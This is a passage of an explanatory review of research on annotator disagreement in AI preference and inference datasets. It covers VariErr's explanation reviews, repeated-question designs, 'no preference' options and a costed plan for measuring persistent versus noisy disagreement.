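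Xu, Ye and colleagues trained chatbots on flipped comparisons using direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward model. They chose which labels to flip partly by features such as answer length. The win rate is how often an AI judge preferred the trained chatbot's answer to its starting version's, with ties counting as half a win.

| Labels flipped | HH Golden: accuracy | HH Golden: win rate | UltraFeedback: accuracy | UltraFeedback: win rate |
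|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 87% | 68% | 67% |
| 10% | 94% | 34% | 62% | 60% |
| 20% | 84% | 30% | 59% | 56% |
| 40% | 59% | 27% | 52% | 64% |

Accuracy can understate or overstate how much flipped labels harm a chatbot. On HH Golden, a dataset in which the better answer is usually obvious, flipping 10% of the labels barely reduced accuracy but made the chatbot worse than before training. On UltraFeedback, accuracy fell almost to chance, but the chatbot kept most of its advantage.

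Xu, Ye and colleagues propose estimating how likely each label is to be flipped, then discounting or reversing the labels that probably were. With 10% of labels flipped, this kept the win rate on HH Golden at 89%. The method assumes that each comparison had a true label before some outside influence changed it. With real annotators, a minority's sincere preference could look like a flipped label, so the method might reverse it.

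Researchers can easily mistake a different standard for noise. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that people's choices about a simulated robot hand contradicted the programmed reward 60% of the time on one task and 55% on another, and describes this as exceptionally noisy. But random choices would contradict the reward only about half the time, so at 60% people may have been judging the hand's movements by something the programmed reward left out.

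## Asking annotators for their reasons to separate mistakes from defensible readings

A label that differs from the majority may be a mistake or a considered judgment, and the label alone is not enough to tell which. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) asked annotators to explain each label and, at least a month later, to judge whether the explanations made sense.

Their task was natural language inference. The annotator reads two statements, assumes the first is true, and decides whether the second must then be true (entailment), must be false (contradiction) or could be either (neutral). The 500 pairs of statements came from a collection on which earlier annotators had often disagreed. The four annotators were the paper's first author and master's students in computational linguistics. They could give a pair more than one label, and they explained each label in one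 sentence. This produced 1,933 explanations, not counting "I don't know" answers.

In the second round, each annotator saw every explanation for a pair, including their own, in random order and without names. They said whether each one made sense as a reason for its label.

### How a label came to count as an error

In one pair, the first statement was that the price of newspaper preprints might be "as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece", and the second was "Newspaper preprints can cost as much as $5."

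| Label | Annotator | Reason | Did its author approve it later? | Other annotators who approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 4 | "5 dollars for a piece of newspaper" | No | 0 of 3 |
| Neutral | 1 | The text says how low the price may be, not how high | Yes | 3 of 3 |
| Neutral | 3 | The text gives no maximum price | Yes | 3 of 3 |
| Contradiction | 2 | The text says 5 or 6 cents, not $5 | No | 2 of 3 |

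Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error if none of the annotators who chose it still approve of their own reason, and as legitimate variation if at least one does. Here, entailment and contradiction both counted as errors, although two other annotators accepted the reason given for contradiction.

For another pair, two labels remained after the annotators reviewed the reasons. The first statement said that students of human misery can "savor" its sadness, and the second said that they will be delighted by it. Annotator 2 chose entailment because savoring something implies delight. Annotator 3 chose neutral because the students might be delighted or tortured. Both later approved their own reasons. Annotator 1 had also chosen neutral, but on review rejected the reason for neutral and accepted the one for entailment.

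| | Before the second round | Approved by the author | Approved by at least two others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations | 1,933 | 1,712 | 1,601 |
| Labels, counting each once per pair | 878 | 749 | 642 |
| Average labels per pair | 1.76 | 1.50 | 1.28 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

By this rule, 129 of the 878 labels (14.7%) were errors. Removing them reduced the average number of labels beyond the first from 0.76 to 0.50 per pair, so about two-thirds of the variation remained. Weber-Genzel and colleagues also report self-identified errors on 188 pairs, but 129 errors cannot affect more than 129 pairs. The larger figure probably counts every pair on which someone rejected one of their own reasons.

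The rise in alpha is less informative than it looks, because keeping only the labels that other annotators approve is bound to raise agreement. Even the annotators' judgments of their own reasons were not independent, since they had just read everyone else's reasons.

### What approving a reason can show

Like the majority vote it was meant to replace, the rule favors labels that more annotators chose. Annotators rejected about 11% of their own explanations. If they did so independently, a label chosen by one annotator would be an error 11% of the time, but a label chosen by two would be an error only about 1% of the time. When the researchers ranked labels from fewest annotators to most, 42 of the first 100 were errors, compared with about 15 in a random 100.

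Some labels are also easier to defend than others. Only 6% of neutral labels were errors, compared with 20% of entailments and 25% of contradictions. An annotator can nearly always justify "neutral" by pointing to something the text leaves out.

In *EVADE*, Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025) asked four language models to explain the possible labels for the same 500 pairs and let them skip any label they couldn't justify. The models skipped very few. Three averaged 3.00 labels per pair, the maximum, and the fourth averaged 2.87. The models also rated their own reasons from 0 to 1. Average ratings ranged from 0.71 to 0.85 when a model saw one reason at a time, and from 0.50 to 0.73 when it saw all its reasons for a pair together. If people also rate reasons lower when they see them together, Weber-Genzel and colleagues were right to show annotators the competing reasons.

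Zuo and colleagues hope that models can replace the costly second round. Removing the errors that models found improved another model's training more than removing those that people found. But they measured the improvement by how well the trained model predicted the spread of labels in a large crowd, and deleting sincere but rare labels could also improve that prediction. For example, if one of four annotators chooses a label that 3% of the crowd would choose, it makes up a quarter of the labels for that item.

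Other annotators' opinions of a label are not a reliable substitute for the opinion of the annotator who chose it, either. Of the 100 labels whose reasons the other annotators liked least, only 46 were errors according to the annotators who chose them. Those annotators may have been right about the other 54, or they may have been unwilling to change their minds.

### Items, annotators and pairs of annotators

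Chew and colleagues used VariErr to estimate how much each source of disagreement contributes. Their basic model is

tendency to give the correct label = true label + item difficulty + annotator's tendency + passing variation

An S-shaped curve like the one in the Bradley-Terry model converts this tendency into a probability. Item difficulty affects all annotators, while an annotator's tendency stays the same across items. Temporary variation includes lapses, such as marking "Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth" true once and false another time.

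For tasks without a single correct answer, Chew and colleagues replace the true label with a personal one:

annotator's own truth for an item = shared reading + that annotator's stable departure from it

For example, one annotator might always find "You're being ridiculous" offensive and another never. Neither is making an error by their own standard.

If people read items in systematically different ways, some of them should accept each other's reasons unusually often. The researchers therefore modelled the log-odds of acceptance, which is the logarithm of the chance that a judge accepts an explanation divided by the chance that the judge does not:

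log-odds of acceptance = average + item + author + judge + author–judge pair

In an average case, the chance of acceptance was about 91%. The last column below, calculated from the study's estimates, gives the chance when one component is one standard deviation less favourable than average.

| Component | What a low value means | Variance | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item | Everyone finds reasons for this item less convincing | 0.94 | 78% |
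| Author | Everyone finds this person's reasons less convincing | 0.02 | 89% |
| Judge | This person is strict | 1.16 | 77% |
| Author–judge pair | This judge is unusually hard on this author | 0.23 | 86% |

Chew and colleagues reason that if all annotators were trying to identify the same truth, differences between items would account for far more of the variation than anything else. Because judges and pairs also contributed to the variation, the researchers conclude that the disagreement is mostly systematic variation between people, not random noise.

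The estimates support a weaker conclusion, because the largest component is strictness, and a strict judge may read the sentences exactly as a lenient one does. Differences in reading should appear in the pair component, whose variance is only a quarter of the item component's. Even that may be too high, because in 4 of the 16 pairs annotators judged their own reasons, and if they were kinder to themselves, this would be counted as alignment in the model.

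The four variances add up to 2.35. By convention, a model of this type also has a leftover variance of 3.29, so the structured part is about 42% of the total. Some of the leftover may be structured too, such as a judge's lasting objection to one particular explanation. No judge was asked the same question twice, so we can't separate that from chance.

For the same reason, the data contain no real estimate of passing variation. Chew and colleagues report a small variance of 0.05 between two "trials", but these are two ways of scoring the same annotation. The first is based on whether the label matches the consensus, and the second also on whether the explanation made sense.

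In a separate model of how often people rejected their own reasons, the rate varied greatly between annotators but almost not at all between items. The model estimates that a typical annotator rejects about 7% of their own reasons, while one who is a standard deviation more self-critical rejects 21% and one who is a standard deviation less self-critical rejects 2%. Four people are too few to measure this spread well. But if the estimates are even roughly right, the number of "errors" in VariErr depends heavily on how willing the annotators were to reject their own reasons, since someone who never does so makes no errors by definition.

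Annotators were also less likely to reject their own reasons on ambiguous items, with odds about a third lower. Chew and colleagues infer that people find their own readings coherent even where others disagree. Part of the difference in odds, however, comes from how ambiguity is defined. An item counts as ambiguous if annotators judged more than one label valid, so an annotator who stands by an unusual label helps to make the item ambiguous.

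### Recognisable ways of explaining

If annotators have lasting habits of judgment, their explanations should be recognisable. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, using VariErr and a second dataset. In the second dataset, four annotators scored how likely two questions were to be paraphrases, on a scale from −5 to 5, and explained their scores.

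The researchers used software to turn each label and explanation into a list of numbers, then subtracted the part that reflected the sentences under discussion. They trained a classifier on half of the items to predict who wrote each explanation. On the other half, it identified the annotator correctly 56.5% of the time from a single VariErr explanation, compared with 25% for guessing. Given the average of 50 explanations by one person, it was correct 96.4% of the time. On the paraphrase data, its accuracy was 87.5% from one explanation and 100% from ten.

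To check that these differences did not come from the items, the researchers shuffled the annotators' names within each item 5,000 times. They compared simple features of the explanations, such as length, negation and words like "might". In VariErr, the annotator's identity accounted for an average of 3.9% of the variation in a feature, against 0.6% after shuffling. The habits are real but slight, and averaging 50 explanations makes them easy to detect because most of what is specific to each item cancels out.

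Some of these habits are writing style. The classifier was still 98% accurate on groups of 20 explanations after the researchers removed what the simple features could predict, but they do not claim that the remainder is pure reasoning. No one labelled the same item twice, so the habits are stable across items but may not be stable over time, and an annotator with a recognisable way of explaining could still change their mind about an item.

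The paraphrase scores are better evidence of a lasting difference in judgment. One annotator gave low scores 59% of the time, while another gave high scores 79% of the time on the same questions. Random slips would not produce that gap. The two may have had different ideas of what a paraphrase is, or used the scale differently.

### One expert and three myths

In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) tested how stable a single annotator's work was over time. Shvets divided English translations of three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven story roles, such as "contact", "exchange" or "negotiation". Shvets annotated each myth three times, with five weeks to ten months between rounds.

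| Myth | Kappa for where segments begin | Kappa for their roles |
|---|---|---|
| *Inanna and Enki* | 0.73 | 0.29 |
| *Inanna's Descent* | 0.66 | 0.20 |
| *Gudea Cylinders* | 0.47 | 0.17 |

Depending on the comparison, 47% to 78% of the boundaries from one round fell exactly on a boundary from another, compared with 3% to 21% expected by chance. The roles changed much more. In 30 cases in *Inanna's Descent*, a role began one stretch of text earlier or later than in another round, compared with 12 expected by chance. The *Gudea Cylinders* showed a similar shift, but *Inanna and Enki* did not. Shvets noticed this pattern before designing the test for it, so it needs confirmation on new data.

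Shvets's case alone shows that an expert can agree with their earlier self about where the parts of a text begin but disagree about what the parts are. Shvets had invented the categories, so unfamiliarity with them cannot explain the disagreement. Researchers should therefore report reliability separately for each question they ask about a text.

One reader's results cannot show how common this is or what causes it. The seven roles had names but no definitions, and neighbouring stages of a story are easy to confuse. Choosing among seven roles also leaves more room for change than deciding whether a segment begins at a given point. Shvets nevertheless suggests that if labels in supposedly human data are as stable as the boundaries, they may have come from an AI model. But a careful person with clear definitions might well produce labels that stable. Three AI models mostly showed smaller gaps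 between the two kappas than Shvets did, but one nearly matched Shvets's gap on the *Gudea Cylinders* (0.291 against 0.298). The models also repeated the task almost immediately.

If Shvets had reviewed the old roles in the retest instead of choosing new ones, Shvets might have approved many of them, since a passage between two stages can reasonably take either name. In VariErr's second round, Weber-Genzel and colleagues asked annotators whether a reason made sense, not which label they would choose now. The 89% approval rate therefore doesn't measure retest agreement, and is probably higher than retest agreement would have been.

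### From readings to preferences

Much of the VariErr procedure would work for comparisons of AI answers. Annotators could write a reason with each choice and return a month later. They should first choose again without seeing their earlier answer, to keep the retest uncontaminated. Only then should they read everyone's anonymized reasons and say whether they would revise their choice.

The error rule would transfer less well. The rules of the task make "5 dollars for a piece of newspaper" a bad reason for entailment, but "I prefer the shorter answer" is a good reason for a preference, so few people would reject it a month later. Asking for reasons would be most useful for catching misreadings, like those that divided some of the experts in TASTE. For example, an annotator might praise an answer for citing a source that it does not cite.

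An annotator's stated reason may also differ from what led to the choice, as with the annotators who justified answers they had not chosen. Having annotators write the reason at the same time as the label, as in VariErr, prevents that mistake, but they can still choose on impulse and then look for an argument.

Even a sincere, stable reason may show only how a person reads a sentence. The annotators who disagreed about "savor" may keep disagreeing, but they disagree about a word, not about what matters in life. To find disagreements about values, a developer could ask annotators whether each opposing reason is true and whether it changes their choice. Someone who agrees that an answer is more detailed but still prefers the other one probably gives detail less weight.

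### Modelling groups instead of collecting reasons

The second round of VariErr required 7,732 judgments for 500 pairs, more than 15 per pair. The number of judgments grows with the square of the number of annotators, because everyone judges everyone's reasons. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) proposes a statistical method that needs only the labels and each annotator's group, such as an age bracket, and no reasons.

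The method assumes that each group has one true label for each item, and that annotators either give their group's label or answer carelessly. It estimates how often each person answers carelessly. If members of a group consistently agree with one another but not with everyone else, the method keeps both labels. MACE, an older method, assumes one true label for everybody, so it can mistake a consistent minority for careless annotators.

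In simulations with 150 annotators, a fifth of them in a minority group, NUTMEG's estimates of each annotator's reliability correlated with the true values at 0.81 on average, compared with 0.58 for MACE. The simulated annotators behaved exactly as NUTMEG assumes, so the reliability of real annotators would probably be harder to estimate.

Smaller minorities also need far more labels per item. When the minority made up 30% of annotators, five labels per item were enough to recover its views with 92% accuracy. When it made up 10%, even 15 were not enough. With five randomly assigned labels per item, a 10% minority would have no label on about 59% of items, compared with 17% for a 30% minority.

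Ivey and colleagues then trained models on real ratings, grouping annotators by gender, age, race or education. For politeness, models trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted the groups' ratings better than models trained on majority votes, MACE's labels or the raw ratings. For offensiveness, the models did not differ significantly, which the researchers attribute to a lack of systematic disagreement between the groups.

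With preference data, this could stop a developer from discarding a minority as unreliable. But NUTMEG treats all disagreement within a group as carelessness. If two people of the same age firmly disagree about how long a chatbot's answer should be, NUTMEG will tend to rate one of them as less reliable. And if a whole group misreads the instructions in the same way, it will record the misreading as that group's true label.

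## What repeated questions and a "no preference" option can prove about disagreement

Suppose 1,000 people each compare the same two chatbot answers once, and 500 choose each one. The people may form two equal groups with firm, opposite preferences. Each person's preference may vary at random from moment to moment. Or nobody may have a preference, and people clicked at random because the page required a choice. A developer who knew which explanation was true could offer the two groups different answers in the first case, average out the random variation in the second, or record a tie in the third.

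| | Asked once, forced to choose | Same person asked twice | "No preference" offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two firm camps | 50% choose each answer | 100% repeat their choice | 50% choose each answer |
| Everyone varies at random | 50% choose each answer | 50% repeat their choice | 50% choose each answer |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% choose each answer | 50% repeat their choice | Everyone picks "no preference" |

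Saravanan and colleagues use these populations to prove that one-time, anonymous forced choices cannot show what disagreement means. All three populations produce any given set of answers with the same probability, so a test based only on those answers gives the result "two camps" equally often for each. If it gives that result 30% of the time, it is wrong 70% of the time when there are two camps and 30% of the time when there are not. The two error rates always add to 100%, so one of them is at least 50%, however many people answer.

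Uneven splits have the same problem, which only a unanimous result avoids. A 70–30 split could come from people who each choose A with 70% probability, from firm camps of 70% and 30%, or from a population in which 40% firmly prefer A and the rest have no preference. If asked again, these populations would repeat their choices 58%, 100% and 70% of the time, respectively.

Asking twice identifies the camps, and offering "no preference" separates people who vary at random from people with no preference. As the table shows, neither method can do both. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the two methods together are enough to measure the average preference, the persistent disagreement and the share of missing preferences.

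They assume that people without a preference are equally likely to click either answer. If such people tend to click the first answer, forced choices may not show which answer is more popular. For example, if 40% prefer A, 40% prefer B and 20% click whichever comes first, A gets 60% of the choices when it always comes first. Randomising the order fixes this, but it does not help if people without a preference tend to pick the longer answer.

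### Subtracting disagreement within people

Repeats measure persistent disagreement through a simple subtraction. Let *p* be the chance that a particular person chooses A whenever the query comes up, and let *m* be the average of *p* across people. Two different people disagree when one chooses A and the other B:

disagreement between people = 2 × *m* × (1 − *m*)

One person's two answers differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). Averaged over everyone, this is

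disagreement within a person = 2 × (*m* − average of *p*²)

Subtracting the second from the first gives

between − within = 2 × (average of *p*² − *m*²) = 2 × variance of *p*

The variance of *p* is zero if everyone has the same leaning, and largest if half the people always choose A and half always choose B. Saravanan and colleagues score A as +1 and B as −1, which makes their persistent variance four times the variance of *p*. On their scale, the difference between the two kinds of disagreement is therefore half the persistent variance.

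The total variance of a single answer on that scale is twice the disagreement between people. This gives a convenient measure of how much of the variation would recur if everyone answered again:

persistent share = 1 − (disagreement within a person / disagreement between people)

The formula has the same form as Krippendorff's alpha. Its value equals the correlation between people's first and second answers, so Converse's correlation of 0.24 on power and housing implies that roughly a quarter of the variation in answers was persistent. Crowdworkers who labelled offensive texts disagreed with each other 33.3% of the time and with their own earlier labels 25.8% of the time, so the persistent share was about 23%.

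### The kidney patients again

The second kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues, in which 52 people judged the same pairs of patients up to 20 times, has unusually good data for this calculation. On the most evenly divided pair, patient B would gain ten more years of life than patient A, but A had an elderly dependent and had waited longer. A received 52.9% of the choices and B 47.1%:

disagreement between people = 2 × 0.529 × 0.471 = 0.498

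A person with response stability *s* contradicts an earlier answer with probability 2*s*(1 − *s*). To average this over people, we need both the mean stability (86.4%) and its standard deviation (14.4 percentage points):

disagreement within a person = 2 × (0.864 − 0.864² − 0.144²) = 0.194

Correcting for the limited number of repeats means multiplying by 20/19, which gives 0.204. The persistent share is then 1 − 0.204/0.498, or 59%.

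| Patients compared | Split | Between people | Within a person | Persistent share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten more years of life, or a dependent and a longer wait | 53–47 | 0.498 | 0.204 | 59% |
| Five more years of life and a second dependent, or a longer wait and more working hours | 63–37 | 0.465 | 0.215 | 54% |
| A four-year longer wait, or five more years of life and two dependents | 72–28 | 0.404 | 0.180 | 56% |
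| One patient better on most features | 99–1 | 0.016 | 0.018 | None |

These figures are approximate. Some participants saw each pair only about ten times, and if everyone had, the 59% would be 57%. The 52.9% is a share of answers rather than people, so participants who completed more sessions have more influence. This weighting hardly matters when the split is nearly even, because disagreement between people would still be 0.48 at 60–40. With only 52 participants, chance could move the persistent share by about ten percentage points in either direction.

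In the last row, 0.8% of the choices went to the less popular patient. These were probably slips rather than a minority view, because people contradicted themselves about as often as they contradicted one another. A developer who wants to preserve diverse views therefore has little reason to keep them.

The repeated questions also limit how many answers could have come from people with no preference. Such people contradict themselves half the time, so a within-person disagreement rate of 0.204 on the most evenly divided pair means that at most 41% of the answers to it could be theirs. The study did not offer a "no preference" option, so the true figure could be anywhere from zero to 41%.

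A persistent share of 59% could mean that 59% of people have firm views, but the same share would arise if half the people leaned toward one patient and half toward the other, and everyone followed their leaning 88% of the time. Converse and Achen disagreed over this same question, and two answers per person are not enough to resolve it.

Twenty answers per person can show whether people differ in how firm their preferences are. If 59% of people had fixed views and the rest flipped coins, average stability would be about 83%, with a standard deviation of about 20 points. If everyone followed a leaning 88% of the time, the standard deviation would be only about 7 points. The actual average was 86.4% and the standard deviation was 14.4 points, which puts the results between these two cases. Some participants apparently had firm preferences and others almost none, with many in between.

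### How many repeats it takes

Saravanan and colleagues also work out how much data a developer would need to choose a response to disagreement on a particular query. In their rule, the developer seeks better information if too many people have no preference. Otherwise, the developer personalises the chatbot if the persistent variance is above a threshold, and averages the answers if it is below. Suppose the true values are at least 0.1 away from the thresholds and the developer wants a 95% chance of the right decision. The numbers that guarantee this for one query are

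| Kind of data | Amount for one query |
|---|---|
| Pairs of answers from the same person | 15,320 |
| Single forced choices | 61,280 |
| Answers with a "no preference" option | 958 |

The figure for repeats is (32 / 0.1²) × ln(6 / 0.05). To guarantee the right decision on 1,000 queries at once, a developer would need about 37,400 repeat pairs per query.

These are worst-case guarantees, and ordinary estimates need far less data. The paper's formula for the variance of the estimate implies that about 385 repeat pairs are always enough for a margin of error of 0.1, provided the overall split is already well known. If there is as much persistent disagreement as on the kidney pair, about 250 would be enough. But having even 250 people answer twice is practical for only a few important questions.

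Saravanan and colleagues tested their rule on simulated data with 512 single choices per query and up to 64 answers of each of the other kinds. Single choices alone did little better than guessing, and only the combination of repeats and a "no preference" option reliably led to all three responses. Even though the simulated people behaved exactly as the theory assumes, an estimate of persistent variance from 64 repeat pairs is typically off by about 0.12, almost as much as the distance between some of the simulated queries and the threshold.

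The practical solution is to pool queries. A developer can have one person answer each of 400 queries twice and a second person answer each query once. Averaging over the 400 gives reasonably precise figures for disagreement within and between people, and therefore for the persistent share of disagreement in the whole dataset. These averages don't identify which queries have persistent disagreement, but the developer can calculate separate averages for types of query, such as medical questions and requests that a chatbot might refuse.

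When answers are pooled, the paper's simplest estimator squares the average answer to each query, which biases the result when there are few answers. With four answers to an evenly divided query, it understates persistent variance by 0.25 on average, so a true value of 0.60 would average 0.35. Directly comparing answers from pairs of different people avoids this bias.

### Choosing among three answers

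A developer who knows that disagreement is persistent may still not know what the different groups want. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove that one comparison per person may not reveal this, even with unlimited people and every possible pair of answers. In their model, people score answers by adding up features such as length and tone, each multiplied by a personal weight. If half the people have one set of weights and half have exactly the opposite, every comparison splits evenly, whatever those weights are.

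People can reveal more by choosing their favourite of three answers. Suppose half of them like long answers and half like short ones, with each step in length changing an answer's score by 2. The Bradley-Terry model and its extension to three options then predict these choices:

| Answers offered | Half like long, half like short | Everyone indifferent |
|---|---|---|
| Long or medium | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% |
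| Medium or short | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% |
| Long or short | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% |
| Long, medium or short | 44%, 12%, 44% | 33%, 33%, 33% |

The medium answer wins half of its comparisons with either of the others, but it is rarely anyone's favourite. *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements* (2026) makes the more general point that choices among a larger set of options cannot usually be worked out from pairwise comparisons, or vice versa.

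Chidambaram and colleagues use an earlier economics theorem to show that one choice among three options per person is enough to recover the whole distribution of weights. The theorem assumes that answers vary enough on every feature, that the queries people see are unrelated to their tastes, that the distribution doesn't have too many extreme weights, and that each person's choices follow the extended Bradley-Terry model.

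That last assumption matters because the choices would also split 44%, 12% and 44% if everyone liked long answers on some days and short ones on others. The model would still estimate two camps, even though nobody belonged to a lasting one. Three-way choices can therefore describe the camps once repeats have shown that the disagreement is persistent, but they can't replace repeats. Saravanan and colleagues likewise regard the two methods as complementary.

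A developer can also identify someone's weights by collecting many varied comparisons from them. The number needed grows with the number of features. This works when each participant gives hundreds of answers about kidney patients described by five features, but a realistic reward model has far too many features. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* reports, however, that even minimal information about annotators can substantially improve training when their preferences differ.

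Chidambaram and colleagues tested three-way choices on simulated people, each with one of three personalities, two of which were exact opposites. Each person made one choice, picking the phrase that best described them from a set of two or three. A method then sorted the people into types, trained a model for each type, and predicted each type's preferences.

| Type | Trained on two-way choices | Trained on three-way choices | Trained with types known |
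|---|---|---|---|
| First of the opposites | 51.5% | 58.4% | 76.0% |
| Second of the opposites | 55.0% | 58.4% | 77.3% |
| Third personality | 65.1% | 63.4% | 71.0% |

The "no preference" option helped with the opposite personalities, as the theory predicts, but accuracy remained far below what was possible when the types were known. Even when data provably contain enough information, a training method may not be able to extract it from a realistic sample.

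### Estimating each person's usual label

Repeated questions can also correct the scores of AI systems that must make a single decision, such as whether to remove a comment. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) defines an annotator's "primary label" as the one they would give most often if they labelled the same item many times. It estimates the chance that a recorded label differs from the primary one, using questions that some datasets already repeat as attention checks.

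The basic arithmetic reverses the formula for flipped labels in the earlier discussion of reward models. If a share *ε* of labels are slips, equally common in both directions, then

share whose primary label is A = (observed share − *ε*) / (1 − 2*ε*)

For example, if 30% of labels call a comment toxic and 10% of labels are slips, the share of people who would usually call it toxic is (0.30 − 0.10) / 0.80, or 25%. On the kidney pair, stability of 86.4% implies a slip rate of 13.6%. Correcting for these slips barely changes the estimated division between people, raising the share who usually favour patient A from 52.9% to about 54%.

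Gordon and colleagues then compare a system's decision with each annotator's primary label instead of the majority's label. They measured performance with ROC AUC, the chance that a system ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. Developers had reported scores of 0.95 on a well-known toxicity dataset. Even a hypothetical system that always predicted the combined label would score only 0.73 against individual primary labels. The correction made little difference for tasks such as recognising objects in photographs, where people mostly agree.

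This is a useful estimate of how many people will object to a decision, and it can be made without deciding whose label is correct. But a primary label does not show how strongly a person leans. Someone who would call a comment toxic 51% of the time has the same primary label as someone who always would. A person with no preference does not really have a primary label.

The estimated slip rate will also be too low if annotators remember their earlier answers to repeated questions. The method then treats some slips as opinions, which makes the corrected scores look worse than they should. For datasets without repeats, Gordon and colleagues estimate slips from broad patterns in who gave which labels. This probably works less well for people whose views are consistent but unusual.

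### A real division or too few labels

Even when each annotator answers consistently, a small sample can make a question look divisive when most people agree on it. If two of four annotators choose A, the true share of people who prefer A could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 93%. If 200 of 400 choose A, it is probably between 45% and 55%. Adding more annotators would narrow the first range considerably but the second only slightly.

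*Separating Value Disagreement from Data Uncertainty in Pluralistic Preference Data*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, proposes a model that estimates value disagreement and data uncertainty separately. One part learns the average preference, and another learns how widely preferences vary. Each part has its own training signal so that the two do not simply move together. The aim is to decide for each item whether to "collect more annotators" or "preserve disagreement".

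On simulated data with known answers, the model was substantially better than a standard method at ranking items by how much they needed more labels. On a set of contested comparisons from HelpSteer3, a preference dataset, its two estimates were less closely related than the standard method's. This is encouraging, although two estimates can be unrelated even if neither measures the right thing. In a preliminary simulation with annotators whose labels the model had not seen, its recommendations went in the expected direction.

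The model addresses a different problem from repeated questions. Adding more annotators can establish that a query divides people 50–50, but not whether the division would persist. Unless a dataset links repeated answers to the same person, an item marked "preserve disagreement" may contain only noise, even if the split is measured precisely. A developer could use the model to find contested items and then repeat those.

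### Memory, drift and misreading

The subtraction of within-person from between-person disagreement assumes that a person's two answers are independent draws from the same leaning. People who remember an earlier answer violate this assumption. If they copy a share *r* of their answers from memory, then

estimated persistent share = *r* + (1 − *r*) × true persistent share

The 59% for the kidney pair would fall to about 49% if participants had copied a fifth of their answers. Some participants probably recognised a pair after seeing it many times, even with the patients and features reordered. Researchers can look for this by checking whether participants agree with themselves more within a session than across days.

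Drifting opinions have the opposite effect. If someone changes their mind between rounds, the calculation counts the change as noise, even if they held both views sincerely. Varying the gap between rounds can help separate drift from noise, as it did in Converse's panel, because drift, unlike ordinary noise, grows with time. Agreement also falls as people forget their earlier answers, but probably mostly in the first days or weeks.

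Repeats cannot distinguish values from consistent misreadings, such as always taking "more helpful" to mean "longer". Rewording the question can expose some of these cases. If an annotator switches when the question specifies "more helpful to someone in a hurry", the original choice depended on a reading that the new wording excludes. (It may also have become a different question, so the wording needs testing.)

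Repeated questions also don't explain why someone wavers. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that choice rates depend only on the size of a preference relative to the noise. A score difference of 1 with a noise level of 1 produces a 73% chance of choosing A, and so does a difference of 3 with a noise level of 3. That 73% could come from a careful person with a mild preference or a careless person with a strong one. Asking the question a hundred times would not distinguish them, but asking them to rate the strength of their preference might.

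Some people may press a "no preference" button because two answers seem equally good, and others because each answer is better in a way that matters to them. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* proposes a model in which people's priorities stay separate and can conflict, instead of adding up to one score. A single button counts both groups together, so developers could offer separate buttons for "equally good" and "can't decide". They could also improve one answer slightly and ask again. People who thought the two were equal should now prefer the improved answer, while people who were torn may still be unable to choose.

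People who want to finish quickly may also press the "no preference" button. If the same people press it for the same queries both times, they probably lack a preference on those queries, although some may press it out of habit. Saravanan and colleagues show that repeating queries with the button also reveals whether people who often press it tend to favour one answer when they do choose.

Another check is to offer the "no preference" button to a random half of annotators. Suppose 45% of them choose the longer answer, 25% choose the shorter one and 30% press the button. If those 30% would otherwise have split evenly, about 60% of the annotators without a button should choose the longer answer. If 70% do, either the people who pressed the button were leaning towards longer answers or offering it changed how people answered.

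### A study developers could afford

Suppose a developer is collecting 10,000 comparisons with one label each, at $0.50 per label. For another $800, the developer could add a study of repeats:

| Addition | Comparisons | Extra labels | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same annotator two weeks later, same wording | 400 | 400 | Measure noise |
| Same annotator two weeks later, clearer wording | Another 400 | 400 | Find preferences that depend on the wording |
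| A different annotator, original wording | The same 800 | 800 | Measure disagreement between people |
| "No preference" option in the first round | A random 1,000 of the rest | 0 | Measure missing preferences |

The developer should choose the repeated comparisons at random and mix them with new ones. Swapping the left and right answers in the second round would prevent a habit of clicking one side from looking like a stable preference. The developer should also spread the work over at least 100 annotators, so that a few careless people cannot dominate the result.

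As an illustration, suppose different people disagree on 50% of comparisons. The same person disagrees with an earlier answer on 20% when the wording is unchanged and 35% when it is clearer. If the clearer wording does not change the overall split, the same subtraction divides the variation into three parts:

| Part of the variation | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Differences that survive the clearer wording | (50 − 35) / 50 | 30% |
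| Lasting differences tied to the original wording | (35 − 20) / 50 | 30% |
| Noise | 20 / 50 | 40% |

In this case, rewriting the instructions would be at least as useful as personalising the chatbot. Without the reworded comparisons, the developer would have known only that 60% of the variation was persistent and might have attributed all of it to values. The 30% that remains after rewording may still include misreadings. Asking annotators for their reasons after their second choice would reveal some of them.

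With 400 repeats, the estimated persistent share would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points, or slightly more because each annotator contributes several comparisons. If the developer divided the repeats equally among four types of request, the margin for each type would be about 17 points. That would be precise enough to distinguish a type where disagreement is mostly noise from one where it is mostly persistent, but not to detect smaller differences.

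Some annotators will not return after two weeks, and those who do may be more careful than the rest. The developer can partly check for this by comparing the two groups' first-round answers, and can reduce the problem by paying more for the second round.

This design would not show whether people are firmly divided on any particular comparison. To learn that about one important question, such as whether a chatbot should give frank medical advice, a developer would need several hundred people to answer it twice. At $0.50 per answer, asking 400 people twice would cost $400, which is affordable for one question, but doing the same for all 10,000 would cost $4 million.
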